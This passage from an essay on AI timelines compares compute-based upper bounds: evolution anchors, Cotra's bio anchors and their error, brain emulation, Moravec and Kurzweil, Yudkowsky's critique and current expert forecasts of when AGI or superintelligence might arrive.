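Even 10<sup>41</sup> FLOPs may be too low for an upper bound. Animals evolved in a rich environment, and a computer repeating evolution would have to simulate one. Ahuja and Schmidt collected estimates of how much computation this would take. Nuño Sempere's estimate would add only about 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOPs, which is negligible next to 10<sup>41</sup>, but simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 10<sup>60</sup>. Evolution may also have been lucky to produce intelligence. Intelligent observers can only find themselves on a planet where it did, so its success on Earth doesn't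 show how often such a search works. Ege Erdil thinks this could raise the figure by up to six orders of magnitude, or 20 more doublings.

Ahuja and Schmidt instead started from the energy the Earth has received from the Sun. They assumed that living things turn energy into computation about as efficiently as the human body does, and arrived at 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOPs, slightly below Cotra's figure. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the objection about luck still applies.

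### What happened to Cotra's forecast

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10%. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes the other anchors, which compare AI with a human lifetime, the human genome or a neural network as powerful as the brain. The three neural network anchors differ in how much experience a model needs to tell whether a change has improved it.

| Anchor | Typical FLOPs needed | Weight | Doublings beyond the 2031 run |
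|---|---|---|---|
| One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% | None |
| Network, with seconds to minutes of experience per lesson | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% | 9 |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% | 12 |
| Network, with minutes to days per lesson | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% | 17 |
| Network, with days to decades per lesson | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% | 25 |
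| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% | 39 |

The last 10% covered the possibility that all these figures were much too low. Cotra then estimated when someone could afford the computation, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. The resulting probability of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, was 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

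That now looks about 20 years too late. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from algorithms, whose efficiency tripled each year instead of rising by about 30%. Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, and said she had researched this part of the model least. Correcting the growth rates in Tom Davidson's later version of the model moves its date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

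If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, those of 2031 would be about 180,000 times as efficient as those of 2020, a gain of 17 doublings. Nesov's 2031 run would then match the anchor to which Cotra gave the most weight. The evolution anchor would still be more than 20 doublings away, and progress on language models might not reduce the compute needed for an evolutionary search.

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) was too cautious in a similar way. It put the largest runs of the next 20 to 50 years at 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>34</sup> FLOPs, and Nesov expects training runs to reach that range in 2028. It also estimated that a model with between 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> parameters should match anything a human brain does in a second. This was an upper bound on size, since most tasks use only part of the brain. The model that Nesov expects in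 2031 would have 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> parameters, though it would use only a small fraction of them for each token.

One wrong growth rate caused most of the error in Cotra's forecast. Nesov's bound also depends heavily on a growth rate, and an equally large error in the opposite direction would invalidate it.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would copy a human brain into a computer, neuron by neuron. It appeals to people who want an upper bound because nobody would have to understand intelligence to make it work, just as someone can photocopy a book in a language they can't read. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published a roadmap with three requirements:

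1. Scan a brain finely enough to see every connection.
2. Turn the images into a model of how each neuron and connection behaves.
3. Run the model on a fast enough computer.

Computing is the most advanced of the three. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that an emulation would need about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second if only the neurons' spikes matter, and about 10<sup>22</sup> if their detailed electrical behaviour matters too. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene peaks at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, which is already enough for an emulation that models only spikes.

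Scanning is much further behind. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. It is even harder to put a date on the second requirement, because a wiring diagram doesn't fully show how strongly neurons affect each other or how they change with learning. Researchers mapped the 302 neurons of a roundworm in 1986, and decades later they still couldn't reproduce all of its behaviour from the map.

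Automated factories could build microscopes by the million, so an industrial explosion would probably solve the problem of scanning brains. Interpreting the images could require the same kind of slow research as continual learning. Emulation therefore adds a second possible breakthrough to Nesov's argument but doesn't provide an independent date.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec made a simpler calculation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated from the retina that the brain does about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. By extending the trend in computing speed, he predicted that supercomputers would match this, and that human-level AI would arrive, by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed before 2010, but human-level AI had not arrived by then.

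Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, imagines Moravec defending the date by arguing that even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a thousand, faster computers would make up the difference in ten years, so 2020 would be a safe late date. The same arithmetic makes Nesov's bound insensitive to the difficulty of the breakthrough. The 2020 bound failed because more than computing speed was missing.

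The futurist Ray Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that the brain does 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second and that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023. At the price of a leading training system in 2026, $1,000 buys roughly 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, about 450 times too few, though consumer chips are cheaper. Kurzweil's date for AGI, 2029, still looks reasonable even though his hardware forecast was wrong. Moravec was wrong about AI despite being roughly right about hardware. When computers match the brain's speed is evidently a poor guide to when they will match its abilities.

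A commenter on *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* noticed that Nesov's scenario resembles Kurzweil's, which puts the singularity in 2045, long after AGI. Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why computing should keep improving at its old pace for decades after AI could do the research. Kurzweil answered that the trend would continue because AI would speed up the research. Nesov avoids Yudkowsky's objection by expecting growth to speed up once machines do the work.

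### Yudkowsky's criticism and the replies

Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of superintelligence, thinks all forecasts based on biological quantities share a flaw. He thinks the date of AGI depends on how much compute people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much compute a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first, but they can't measure the other two. Nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, roughly the power the brain uses, and Yudkowsky thinks comparing computation is no better, because AI uses computation so differently from the brain.

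Yudkowsky thinks Cotra allows too little for better algorithms. If efficiency doubled only every two or three years, researchers using the methods of 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 with about 50 times the compute it used. Yudkowsky considers that absurd, because the methods of 2006 couldn't make good use of so much compute. He expected new methods to produce AGI sooner than Cotra's median of 2050.

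In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, then one of the leaders of Open Philanthropy, treats the date in Cotra's report as a soft upper bound. He argues that if people can afford a brute-force method by some date, they will probably have AI by then, through that method or a cheaper one. He says Cotra was not predicting which method would succeed. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, on Cold Takes, he calls the evolution anchor a particularly conservative bound of this kind.

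Yudkowsky had discussed this reply in his essay and objected that the brute-force method might not work at all, in which case being able to afford it would prove nothing. He suspected that a much larger version of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, would stop improving at about the level people expected of GPT-4. But he conceded "some justice" in the complaint that if Cotra's date was predictably too late, as he believed, it was an upper bound after all.

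Events have supported Cotra and Yudkowsky on different points. Models have gone far beyond GPT-4, and according to Astral Codex Ten, no change of method since 2020 has been large enough to undermine Cotra's approach. Because developers also added large-scale reinforcement learning, Yudkowsky's guess about simply enlarging GPT-3 was never cleanly tested. He was right that a median of 2050 was too late, though the reason was faster progress with existing methods.

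### Whether the criticism reaches industrial growth

In Nesov's argument, compute matters because AI uses it to do research, which people can already observe. Forecasters can also measure how much faster research goes when a laboratory gets more chips, which nobody could do for an AGI that didn't yet exist. Nesov doesn't use the brain's computing power to set the date, so the comparison with the brain's 20 watts doesn't address the argument.

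The rest of the criticism still applies. Binder's statistics can help estimate how fast steelworks might multiply, but not how much research a thousandfold increase in compute would make possible. That depends on *k*, the exponent that links research speed to compute, and on the difficulty of the missing idea, which are similar to Yudkowsky's two unmeasured quantities. If *k* were 0.25, Nesov would have repeated Moravec's mistake of predicting the hardware correctly but being wrong about the AI.

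Yudkowsky also warns that ignorance of one step can ruin a forecast with many steps, even if the forecaster has studied the others carefully. For an upper bound, this matters only if the unknown step could cause a delay, for example because of an unexpected obstacle in chipmaking.

He also objects more broadly to forecasts that land in a comfortable range. Under "Platt's law", named after the writer Charles Platt, forecasters always put strong AI about 30 years away. Cotra's forecast of 2050 fitted exactly, and Nesov's date is only 24 years away. Karnofsky replies that past forecasts don't follow the law closely, and that people who used Cotra's report reached medians ranging from under 15 years to his own 40. The coincidence is a reason to check Nesov's steps but not to reject them. The novelist Vernor Vinge, for instance, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence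 arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that range could still prove correct.

### Current forecasts

Current forecasts cover different events, most of them easier to reach than superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a research group, starts with an "automated coder", AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate when it will arrive from how much AI speeds up programmers. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. He expected an automated coder to make them 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, putting the automated coder in about May 2028.

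His co-author Brendan Halstead gave it a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. That leaves a 20% chance that even this takes longer, and Nesov's first step is AI that runs its own development, which has to do more than write code. The group has since moved its dates earlier, but in August at least one of its forecasters was not confident enough to support an upper bound. These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so possible regulation doesn't explain the 20%.

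Halstead also used a bound that resembles Nesov's. The group's model leaves out automated chip research and faster chip production. He thinks these would make it quite unlikely that more than five years would pass between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, so he limited this wait to two, five or ten years in three-quarters of his simulations. Nesov allows up to 18 years from the first step to the last, but his last step is superintelligence, which is harder to reach.

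Experts in a much larger survey expect slower progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel would also have to agree that such a system exists. Most experts expected this before 2100, and their median date was 2050.

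The same experts gave only an 11% chance that AI would matter as much by 2040 as the rise of humans did. On average, their expectations of AI's impact had risen slightly since the summer of 2025. They answered before METR's autumn findings about faster progress at Anthropic, so they might give earlier dates now.

The definition on the forecasting site Metaculus is harder to compare with Nesov's. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that it requires robotics, which could delay the date, but that AI could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs or produce new scientific ideas. Metaculus forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, 33 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting political events) used the same definition and gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2048.

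| Forecast | Event | Central estimate or stated chance | Chance left after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, 2026 | Takeoff to superintelligence | 50% by 2032 | Very small without a disruption |
| Cotra's model, 2020 | Transformative AI | Median 2052 | 53% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AGI as Metaculus defines it | 25% by 2048 | Somewhat under 75% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 | Less than 20% |
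| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI that most of the panel recognises | Median 2050 | About half |

The expert panel disagrees with Nesov the most. AGI as the panel defines it is a lower standard than superintelligence, yet the median expert considers it about as likely to arrive after 2050 as before. Nesov excludes bans and wars, which the panel had to consider, but this can't easily explain the whole difference. A 3% yearly chance of a disruption would explain it only if every disruption came before AGI and delayed it past 2050.

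Some well-informed researchers also expect AI to take decades. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Ege Erdil, who doesn't necessarily expect slower benchmark progress than people with short timelines do, but trusts benchmarks less as a guide to how close AI is to doing human work. Naam's measurements of real work partly support him, but even with a fortyfold gap, models need only about eight more doublings to complete half of month-long real projects. For that to take until 2050, each doubling would have to take three years, ten times as long as on METR's tests.
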